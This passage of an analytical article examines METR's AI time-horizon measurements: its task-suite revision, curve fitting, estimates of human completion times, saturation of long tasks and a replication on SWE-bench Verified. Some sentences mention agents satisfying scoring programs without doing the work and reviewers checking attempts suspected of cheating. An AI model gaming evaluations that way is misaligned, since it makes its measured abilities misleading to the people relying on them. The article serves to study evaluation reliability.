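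The evidence for the bend is good. On held-out task families, both of Nguyen and Fithian's flexible models beat a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. But six systems accounted for much of the total improvement, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from noise. The flexible models gave some of those six systems new horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

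Overhead may partly explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human baselines and saw that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 5-minute task and a 15-minute task may therefore differ more in overhead than in difficulty.

The bend does not spoil METR's trend. Once put on the same scale, Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores match METR's original horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than their own recalculated horizons do. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon is a/b, the agent's strength divided by the steepness. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, the same ratio gives a level of difficulty, which the curve then converts into minutes. METR's method in effect skips this conversion because it assumes that the curve is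 a straight line. That assumption is close enough for the two methods to arrive at nearly the same abilities, because an agent's ability score depends on its results on every task in the suite, and the level stretch covers only some of them.

METR's plot is thus a more reliable measure of ability than of task length. GPT-4's figure of 3.5 minutes ranks its ability relative to other models, but the tasks it completes half of the time may not be 3.5 minutes long. Nguyen and Fithian think such a number should not be called a time horizon if the curve really bends. They also warn that the match was not guaranteed, and that a suite with longer tasks could bend the curve again.

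This also makes the doubling time calculated from GPT-4 less reliable. If GPT-4's true horizon were 7 minutes, the doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5 would be 5.8 months instead of 4.9. The same twofold error in GPT-2's horizon would change the doubling time calculated from GPT-2 only from 6.1 months to 6.6.

### Whether seconds and hours share one scale

Fitting one curve to file-picking questions and eight-hour projects assumes that human time tracks difficulty at both ends. Adam rejected the idea that time can be a general unit of difficulty in the 2025 LessWrong essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult because they need a lot of computation, involve persuading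 someone, or depend on science that nobody yet understands, and Adam doubted that hours could measure all of these.

The essay's objection was aimed at time horizons as a whole, and especially at forecasts of transformative AI. It is easiest to see in SWAA, because the nature of the work changes along with its length. Kwa and colleagues describe tasks under a minute as measuring knowledge relevant to software engineering. At around ten minutes, a task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, and only at about an hour could it stand alone as a piece of work worth paying for. No SWAA task requires planning, using tools or recovering from a mistake, the abilities to which Kwa and colleagues credit much of the later progress. The model set-up changes at the same point as the tasks, from a plain prompt to an agent with tools.

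METR's defence is empirical. One of the paper's authors replied under the essay with a list of the paper's checks against outside evidence, the first being that the trend without SWAA agrees with the trend since 2019. Another commenter answered, fairly, that this does not address the conceptual point, since both versions of the suite consist mostly of software tasks. In the January note, METR argued that a rough horizon for GPT-2, from a benchmark without a severe bias, is enough to fix the slope. On this view, human time only has to predict difficulty, not be the same thing as difficulty.

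Averaged over all models, success across the whole suite falls steadily with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.83). Human time predicts success less well in places, such as the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks, with few tasks in the gap to show what happens there. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between human time and success on video-understanding tasks and doubted that horizons were sound there.

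The objection therefore weakens the case for taking GPT-2's two-second time horizon literally and for treating the 13 doublings since 2019 as growth in a single ability. It applies less to the growth since 2023, which Kwa and colleagues could measure without SWAA. Excluding the short tasks leaves a shorter record with wider error bars, and gives a doubling time of 172 days, which is shorter than the estimate that includes them.

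## The January 2026 revision and how it changed the trend

On 29 January 2026 METR replaced its first suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, and tested 14 previously measured models on the new tasks. Because the models were the same, the revision is close to an experiment on the choice of tasks. METR reported that the new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but that the doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Besides changing the tasks, however, METR left out some models, switched to different software for running agents, and collected fresh attempts, whose results vary by chance.

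### What METR changed in the suite

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. All the new tasks came from HCAST, which the first suite had used only in part, and had passed METR's quality checks after the original paper was published. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so the suite needed longer ones. The revision increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error bars for the strongest models.

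| Source | TH1 | Removed | Added | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 13 | 73 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 15 | 73 | 228 |

Of the 53 altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. METR generally altered or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring program had errors, or an agent could easily satisfy the program without doing the work.

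Fixing a confusing description or a faulty scoring program should lengthen horizons, because these flaws make capable agents fail. Removing a task that is easy to cheat on should shorten horizons if reviewers missed the cheating, because the task can make an agent look more capable than it is. METR did not measure the effects of the additions, removals and alterations separately.

The tasks that determine recent models' horizons changed more than the suite as a whole. Models since GPT-4 answer nearly all SWAA questions correctly, so their horizons depend on the longer tasks, and METR kept only 89 of the original 104 longer tasks. If all 53 altered tasks were longer ones, as seems likely, only 36 of the 162 longer tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from TH1.

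### Older models fell and newer ones rose

METR published old and new horizons, in minutes, for seven of the 14 models:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

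On METR's old tasks, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's, but on the new tasks their horizons were nearly the same.

The doubling times, with the growth per year that each implies, are:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
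| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. That figure reflects the doubling time, which fell 21%, from 165 days to 131. The growth rate rose 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. For horizons to grow from a little over five hours to a working month of 167 hours takes five doublings, or about 2.3 years at the old rate and 1.8 at the new one.

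The revision steepened the trend mainly by lowering the estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions, which accounts for about 60% of the steepening. These are the oldest models in the fit to models released since 2023, so they have the most leverage on its slope. GPT-5 accounts for about 16% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 5%. If the two GPT-4 horizons had not changed, the doubling time would have fallen only to about 150 days.

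The same two models hardly affect the trend since 2019. METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the average release date in that fit is about November 2023. Lower horizons near that date shift the line down without tilting it much. METR noted only that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

### The models METR left out

METR re-ran 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. It left out the other 19 because their developers had withdrawn them, they needed a substantially different scaffold, or they were far from the frontier at release. The trend lines use only models that had the longest horizon when they were released. TH1 included 14 such models released since 2023, and METR re-ran 11 of them. The three missing models, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all came out in the second half of 2025.

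Leaving out the three models barely changed the slope by itself. A line fitted to the old horizons of all 14 models gives METR's doubling time of 165 days, and a line fitted to the old horizons of the other 11 gives 164.

### The move to new software

METR had run its agents on Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023. For TH1.1 it moved to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. These platforms set up each task, run the agent and record the result. Switching platforms can also change the agent's scaffold and prompts.

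To separate the software from the tasks, METR ran three models on both task suites under both platforms. The horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks clearly affected o3's horizon more than the switch from Vivaria to Inspect did. Run in Vivaria, they lengthened it from 94 to 116 minutes, and switching to Inspect then added only three minutes. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret, because each change alone cut its horizon by about a third and both together cut it by 46%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed.

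METR also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks under both platforms. All five models' horizons under Inspect were within the Vivaria confidence intervals, but METR pointed out that this is a weak test, because the intervals allow for a different choice of tasks and the tasks here were identical. It therefore ran a paired test, which compares a model's success on each task between platforms so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. Only three individual tasks differed significantly, no more than chance would produce in a suite of this size, and METR found no pattern in the outliers.

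METR's conclusion that the software explains a small share of the change seems right for the trend since 2023, though the evidence is better for some models than for others. It is strongest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which METR ran on the new tasks under Vivaria before the model was withdrawn. The new software therefore cannot have caused the 35% fall in that model's time horizon. The November version's 57% fall may include a software penalty like the one measured for GPT-4o on the old tasks. GPT-4o accounts for only about a tenth of the trend's steepening, whatever caused its fall.

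### Chance and the overlapping intervals

The software test also suggests how far a horizon can move by chance. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose 34%, from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, yet the paired test found no significant difference in its success rates. Claude Opus 4.5's 11% rise is well within that range, and part of GPT-5's 55% rise may also be noise.

The effect of chance in the choice of tasks is harder to judge. The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside METR's interval for the old one, 129 to 211 days. METR warned against concluding from this that the two suites agree, because the interval describes how much the doubling time would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks each time. TH1.1 shares many tasks with TH1, and any luck in choosing those tasks affects both results equally. Overlapping suites should therefore agree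 more closely than independent ones, so a gap of 34 days is more surprising than it looks.

A rough calculation shows how much more. Suppose that each suite's result behaves like an average over its tasks, with m tasks in the old suite, n in the new one and k in both. The variance of the difference between the two results is then proportional to

1/m + 1/n − 2k/(mn)

For the longer tasks, m is 104 and n is 162. If the suites had no tasks in common, the drop from 165 to 131 days would be about 1.4 standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. If the 36 unaltered tasks count as shared, the figures are 1.7 standard deviations and 9%. If all 89 retained tasks count, they are 2.5 standard deviations and about 1%. The right figures are presumably between the last two cases, since an altered task is still partly the same task. The calculation ignores task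 families and the change of software, but it suggests that luck in drawing tasks from one unchanged population is a possible but weak explanation for the drop.

### A slightly different distribution of difficulty

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty". Difficulty here means how hard tasks are for AI when they take people the same time. A difference in difficulty could change the doubling time only if it varied with task length, because a uniform difference would move every horizon by the same factor.

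Suppose five-minute tasks in the new suite are as hard for AI as eight-minute tasks were in the old one, and four-hour tasks are as hard as three-hour tasks were. A model with a horizon of eight minutes would drop to five, and a model with a horizon of three hours would rise to four. The horizon then doubles 4.5 times between the two models on the old suite and 5.6 times on the new one, over the same period, so progress looks 24% faster. The table of horizons shows the same pattern, as the shorter horizons fell and the longer ones rose.

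In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single horizon because errors are strongly correlated between models. A suite with unusually easy tasks, for example, raises all their measured horizons. The revision qualifies this argument, which holds for models of similar strength. The horizons of models as far apart as GPT-4 and GPT-5 moved in opposite directions, because each horizon depends most on tasks near that model's level.

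The drop in GPT-4's horizon from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may also be exaggerated, and it need not mean that the new tasks are much harder. Both values lie in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in success changes the horizon a lot.

For the longest tasks, the result depends on human times that METR mostly estimated. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions. A week before the revision, METR published a warning from its researcher Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. If the estimates are too long, the measured horizons of the newest models are too long as well, and the measured growth in horizons since 2023 is too fast. Ordinary uncertainty in human times matters less. ErnestScribbler found that it widens the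 confidence intervals of horizons by only 14%.

The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 affected both suites. The faulty method added a penalty that made every fitted curve too shallow, which, according to METR, tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. This steepened the trend. The mistake can't be the main reason for the difference between the suites, but it makes the 131-day doubling time too short. Lowering the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 20%, the largest reduction METR reported, brings the doubling time to about 136 days.

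The LessWrong essay *METR Time Horizons* argued that the revision confirmed a speed-up that the original paper had only suggested, and put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.5 months. That figure averages a four-month trend, which the essay dates to 2024–25, and a three-month trend, which it dates to 2025 alone. These appear to be the trends that METR dates from 2023 and from 2024. The old tasks had already shown the speed-up, with a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and the revision made it larger.

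The essay acknowledged that the faster pace could be an artefact of METR's tasks, which measure work that AI companies concentrate on. To check this, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. That index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the acceleration is unlikely to be peculiar to METR's suite. It may still reflect companies becoming better at training for benchmarks in general.

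### Leaving out or reweighting groups of tasks

Before the revision, METR's main evidence that the trend did not depend on the task suite came from varying the analysis. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) removed RE-Bench, spread the tasks differently over human completion time, replaced the square-root weighting of families with each of two simpler options, and tried ten combinations of weighting and penalty strength. They called the results largely robust, though they ran these checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis. The paper's first version reported that most of the uncertainty in its forecast came from the limited number of tasks and attempts.

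Both versions of the paper use the same 170 tasks, so comparing them shows how much the trend can change for other reasons. In the first version, the trend since 2023, measured without SWAA, agreed with the trend since 2019 to within 11%. In the later version, which added o3, the recent trend was about 20% faster. The doubling time for models released in 2024 changed more, from 104 days to 143. That 39-day difference is larger than the 20 days by which TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2024. Trends over one or two years are therefore sensitive to more than the choice of tasks, and METR gave no confidence intervals for its figures since 2024.

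In its March 2026 note, METR repeated some of these checks on TH1.1, and dropping SWAA or the family weights again had little effect. METR also fitted each model's curve with one task family left out at a time and measured how well the curve predicted that family. The predictions were better when all models shared a single steepness than when each model had its own, so much of the apparent difference in steepness between models seems to be noise from the particular families in the suite.

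Leaving out the public tasks had a much larger effect, but only on one model. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but the statements and solutions of 34 are public (28 from HCAST, one from SWAA and all five from RE-Bench). Without them, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

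Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one RE-Bench task, and succeeded on a quarter of its attempts at two others and half at a fourth. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at three of these tasks and on 86% at the other. All four are eight-hour tasks, and each counts as its own family, so the square-root rule doesn't reduce their weight.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are genuine. RE-Bench tasks ask the agent to optimise something, such as a model's accuracy or a program's speed, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work in other tests too. Removing RE-Bench had made little difference in 2025, when models failed most of its tasks. A year later, one model could do them, and removing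 these five tasks out of 228 changed its horizon by nearly five hours.

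## The shortage of long tasks and the unreliable estimates of 2026

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its plot on 20 February 2026, three weeks after publishing the revised suite. The suite was already "nearly saturated", according to METR's progress report for that winter. A suite is saturated when an agent solves nearly every task, leaving too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%.

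The additional long tasks had made the estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, more precise. The upper limit of its 95% confidence interval fell from 21 hours on the old suite, or 4.4 times the estimate, to 12 hours on the new one, or 2.3 times the estimate. This improvement came from the new tasks, because when METR ran the old tasks on the new software, the upper limit was still 4.7 times the estimate.

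When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated times. The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty that comes from having few long tasks, but increased the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR's intervals leave out the second kind because they treat every human time as exact.

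METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It had first published a higher figure, which it lowered on 3 March when it corrected its fitting mistake. The correction cut recent horizons by at most 20%, so the first figure can't have been much above 15 hours. The upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5's on the old suite. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the 89-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2024, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

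The raw results are easier to interpret than the horizon because they don't depend on a fitted curve, though they do depend on the estimated human times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but thought these successes were enough to abandon a January forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The new guess was over 100 hours.

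In May, METR stopped giving precise figures for the strongest models. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR called results in this range "unstable and less meaningful" than those in ranges with more tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR added no models to the plot after it. The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported followed in November.

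### Estimating a horizon beyond the last tasks

If an agent's horizon is well inside the range of task lengths in the suite, there are shorter tasks that it mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. The fitted curve has to cross 50% between them, whatever its exact shape. A very strong agent usually passes almost every task, so the crossing point depends on how far the curve extends past the longest tasks before it falls to 50%, and therefore on its steepness, b.

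A hypothetical agent that succeeds on 75% of eight-hour tasks has three-to-one odds of success, so its log-odds are log(3), or 1.10. If the log-odds fall by b each time the human time doubles, the agent reaches even odds, a 50% success rate, after 1.10/b doublings. If b is 0.6, that takes 1.83 doublings, and the horizon is 8 × 2^1.83, or about 28 hours. If b is 0.4, it takes 2.75 doublings, and the horizon is about 54 hours.

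| Human time | Success if b = 0.6 | Success if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 91% |
| 8 hours | 75% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 62% | 67% |
| 30 hours | 49% | 58% |

The long tasks provide little evidence for choosing between these two curves. At 16 hours, their predicted success rates differ by about five percentage points. Repeated attempts at one task mostly end the same way, so five tasks provide little more information than five coin tosses, and the success rate measured on them has a standard error of about 21 points. METR would need roughly 400 independent tasks of that length to detect a five-point difference with reasonable confidence.

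The easiest tasks therefore strongly affect the estimated steepness. On one-minute tasks, the steeper curve predicts fewer than two failures in a thousand attempts and the flatter one about nine, so a few careless failures are enough to make the flatter curve fit better. Opus 4.6's published horizons at 50% and 80% success correspond to a steepness b of about 0.4. When METR replaced the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, b rose to about 0.65, so the two invented curves are close to the two fits to Opus 4.6's results.

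The same mechanism explains the lopsided interval. Some of the resampled suites used to compute it contain few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, and in those the curve doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. Suites with many such failures can't shorten the horizon as much, because the model's many successes on tasks of a few hours keep the curve high at those lengths. The upper limit is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is less than half of it.

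### Other curves and other human times

In a March 2026 note, METR researcher Alexander Barry examined how much reasonable changes to the analysis would affect the results. He focused on Opus 4.6, the model whose time horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, and tried eleven alternatives to the usual curve.

Several of these alternatives limit the influence of failures on easy tasks. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, because people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Another uses a curve that approaches certainty much more slowly. A third keeps the logistic curve but minimises squared errors, which penalises a surprising failure less. Others smooth the observed success rates without assuming a fixed formula. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Giving every model's curve the same steepness produced one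 of the lower figures, about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. These errors add noise to the result and also make the longest tasks in the suite look longer than they are. If most long tasks really take about eight hours and the estimates err in both directions, the tasks listed at 20 hours will mostly be ones whose estimates were too high. An agent that solves them gets credit for 20-hour work, so its measured horizon is too long.

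The first of Barry's two corrections lowered every human time above eight hours to eight, which cut recent horizons by 10 to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, and Barry took this as a sign that tasks with grossly overestimated human times aren't responsible for the long horizons. This is reassuring about the models' successes but weak evidence about their horizons, because any horizon above eight hours is an extrapolation once the longest task is eight hours.

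The second correction, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds noise to the data to estimate the effect of the noise already there. Barry multiplied the human times by random errors and refitted the curve, repeating this 200 times at each of several noise levels. He then fitted a formula for how the horizon grows with added noise and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon by between 0 and 150%. The extrapolation shortens it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though Barry considered any reduction from 0 to 60% possible. Before Opus 4.5, the noise had made little difference to 50% horizons.

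| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| One steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these are inside the published interval, though the last is only just inside. Barry concluded that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Still, the alternatives all give lower estimates, which suggests that 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. They affect the plot as a whole much less. Lowering a model's estimate from 12 hours to 8 is a drop of 0.58 doublings, or about 52 days of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

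Estimates of the horizon at 80% success are even less reliable, and two analyses disagree on whether the published figures are too short or too long. Most of Barry's alternative curves raised the 80% horizon for recent models, in some cases doubling it, because a steeper curve stays high for longer before it falls. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* on LessWrong, argued that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, but real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Moss also fitted four growth trajectories to the January 2026 data and found that they fitted equally well, so the data could not show which one future horizons would follow.

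Part of the problem is that METR estimates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two parameters, as it acknowledged in its January note on limitations. If an agent improves only on the hardest tasks, its fitted success curve gets flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not become worse at any task.

### The November reanalysis of human times

Barry left for later a correction for people who attempted a task and failed. ErnestScribbler made this correction in the reanalysis of November 2026, which treated every human time as uncertain. The reanalysis also accounted for the small number of people behind each measured time and the tasks that nobody completed, and it worked out how each of the three affected the horizons and the doubling time.

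Accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47% in this analysis, while Barry's noise adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's by roughly 25 to 40%. Applying both to the 12-hour figure gives roughly 9 to 13 hours. Neither analyst combined them, and the two adjustments may overlap, so the calculation shows only that correcting the known errors in human times doesn't always lower the estimate.

A shared error matters more than random ones. If METR's baseliners were all slower or faster than the professionals they represent, by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. That would put Opus 4.6 at about 5 or 28 hours. An error that large is plausible, since Barry separately estimated that a typical person's time differs from the true length of a task by a factor of about 2.2. Random errors partly average out over the suite, which is presumably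 why including them widened the intervals by only 14%, but a shared error would remain however many tasks METR added.

None of the variations changed the doubling time by 10% or more, but the January revision of the suite cut it by 21% for models since 2023. Judging by these tests, the choice of tasks affects the trend more than errors in human completion times do.

The exception is an error that grows with task length. Such an error could come from the choice of people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test, or from the estimated times. If the human times for the long tasks were twice as long as they should be and the others were right, Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from 12 hours towards 6, while the two-hour horizon of o3, released ten months earlier, would change much less. If Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 6 hours and o3's did not change, the doubling time between the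 two models would rise from 3.9 months to 6.4. An error like this could distort the recent trend without changing the six-year trend much, because the early models' horizons come from short tasks.

### Why long tasks are scarce

Someone has to build each task, people have to attempt it under timed conditions, and reviewers have to check the agents' attempts. All three become more expensive as tasks get longer. At the rates of METR's old bounty, a task that takes a $100-an-hour engineer 30 hours would earn its author $9,000 before any bonus, and fifty such tasks would cost $450,000.

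Timing people costs even more. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, estimated that two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is over $300 an hour, but the rate would be closer to $150 if only about half of the attempts succeeded, as on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, because two successes per task would then take twice as many attempts.

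According to METR, an evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks even on the current suite, although the runs should in theory take about a day. Staff have to restart runs when software breaks and check whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text a model processes, to finish its work. Several reviewers also go over each attempt suspected of cheating, and they have much more to go through when the task is 30 hours long than when it is one hour long.

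The suite's designers also have little time to add long tasks. A time horizon of 12 hours is only 1.3 doublings short of 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. At doubling times between 89 and 131 days, that growth takes four to six months. A new set of 30-hour tasks could therefore be close to saturation by the time people had finished timing it.

These costs influence which long tasks get into a suite. In January METR used tasks that already existed, including five from RE-Bench. Those five don't require waiting for people to finish, because people work for a fixed time and the pass mark is their average score. This suits work where a better score is always possible, such as making a program faster, but not a project that is either finished or not. The method is a cheap way to get a long task with a known length, but it fills the long end of the suite with optimisation problems,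 which favours models that are good at them, such as Opus 4.6.

Precisely specified projects would also fill the gap. Cotra points out that agents have written a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, and have moved a large game to a new platform. Such projects would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thinks that in March 2026, a model with a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's looser tasks already had a horizon above 100 hours on work specified this tightly. Adding compilers to a task suite would give a very different horizon from adding ordinary software projects, even if the human completion times for all the tasks were correct.

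Long tasks that form one coherent piece of work may also be rare in the real world. Cotra argues that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody would split the debugging of one failing test among several people. Building a simple browser game takes about a day and can be split, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually benefits from a written design and from having different people work on different parts. Few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that a one-hour bug fix is, although a mathematician's year spent on one conjecture might be an exception.

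If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly could itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs instead of one person's working time, which would make divisible projects count as shorter.

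Even if someone pays for tasks longer than 30 hours, the relationship between difficulty and human time could bend among them, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty barely rose with human time among these longer tasks, a small gain in ability could take a model from a 40-hour horizon to a 200-hour one. If difficulty rose unusually fast, a large gain in ability would barely lengthen the horizon. METR's straight-line fit would not reveal either change.

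## Repeating the measurement on coding benchmarks built by others

METR wrote or selected nearly all the tasks behind the horizons discussed so far, so a flaw in its selection could affect the whole plot. One way to check is to repeat the calculation on coding benchmarks that other people built and see whether horizons still grow exponentially, double at a similar rate, and have a similar length for a given model.

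Exponential growth is the easiest of these to reproduce. It appears on almost any benchmark whose tasks cover a wide range of human times and whose scores rise steadily, so finding it again is fairly weak evidence. The doubling time is harder to reproduce because errors that differ between short and long tasks distort it. A single model's horizon is harder still because any error in the human times carries over to it.

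### SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues were the first to repeat their measurement, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the developers' fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Tests that the agent never sees then decide the result. The changed code should pass the tests that failed before the fix and still pass those that already passed.

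The human times are estimates by annotators who read the problems but did not solve them. They judged how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and chose one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours. Kwa and colleagues assigned each task the geometric mean of its band's two ends. They took published results for six models, treated issues from the same project as one task family, and fitted their usual curve.

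| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

On SWE-bench Verified, the horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Those two figures cover different sets of models. The gap is slightly larger when the models are the same, since a line fitted to the six models in the table gives 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and about 155 on METR's tasks. The horizons are close only for the strongest model, o1, whose horizon is slightly shorter on METR's tasks. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon nearly eight times longer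 on METR's tasks.

### Why horizons grew faster on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues blamed the time bands. To check them, they had people solve six of the problems under timed conditions.

| Annotators' band | Time used in the fit | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (four tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | not timed |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (two tasks) |
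| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | not timed |

The short tasks took people about eight times as long as the fit assumed, but the longer ones took about as long as it assumed. Weak models' measured horizons depend on the short tasks and are therefore much too short, which makes the increase in horizon from weak to strong models look steeper than it was.

A rough correction shows that error in the annotators' time estimates could explain the whole gap. In the fit, the two timed bands are 4.9 doublings of human time apart, but by the measured times they are only 2 doublings apart. If the error shrinks evenly between them on a logarithmic scale, each doubling on the annotators' scale is really about 0.4 of a doubling, and the doubling time rises from 70 days to about 170, close to the 155 days on METR's tasks. But only four short tasks were timed, and their times ranged from 8 to 84 minutes. Moving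 their average by one standard error in either direction gives a doubling time anywhere from about 125 to 280 days.

Familiarity with the code probably causes much of the error. METR's contractors had to learn an unfamiliar project, whereas the annotators imagined an engineer who already knew it. Half an hour of reading turns a 4-minute fix into a 34-minute one, but lengthens a two-hour fix by only 25%. Kwa and colleagues saw something similar when they tested agents on tasks from METR's own code. Agents did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted.

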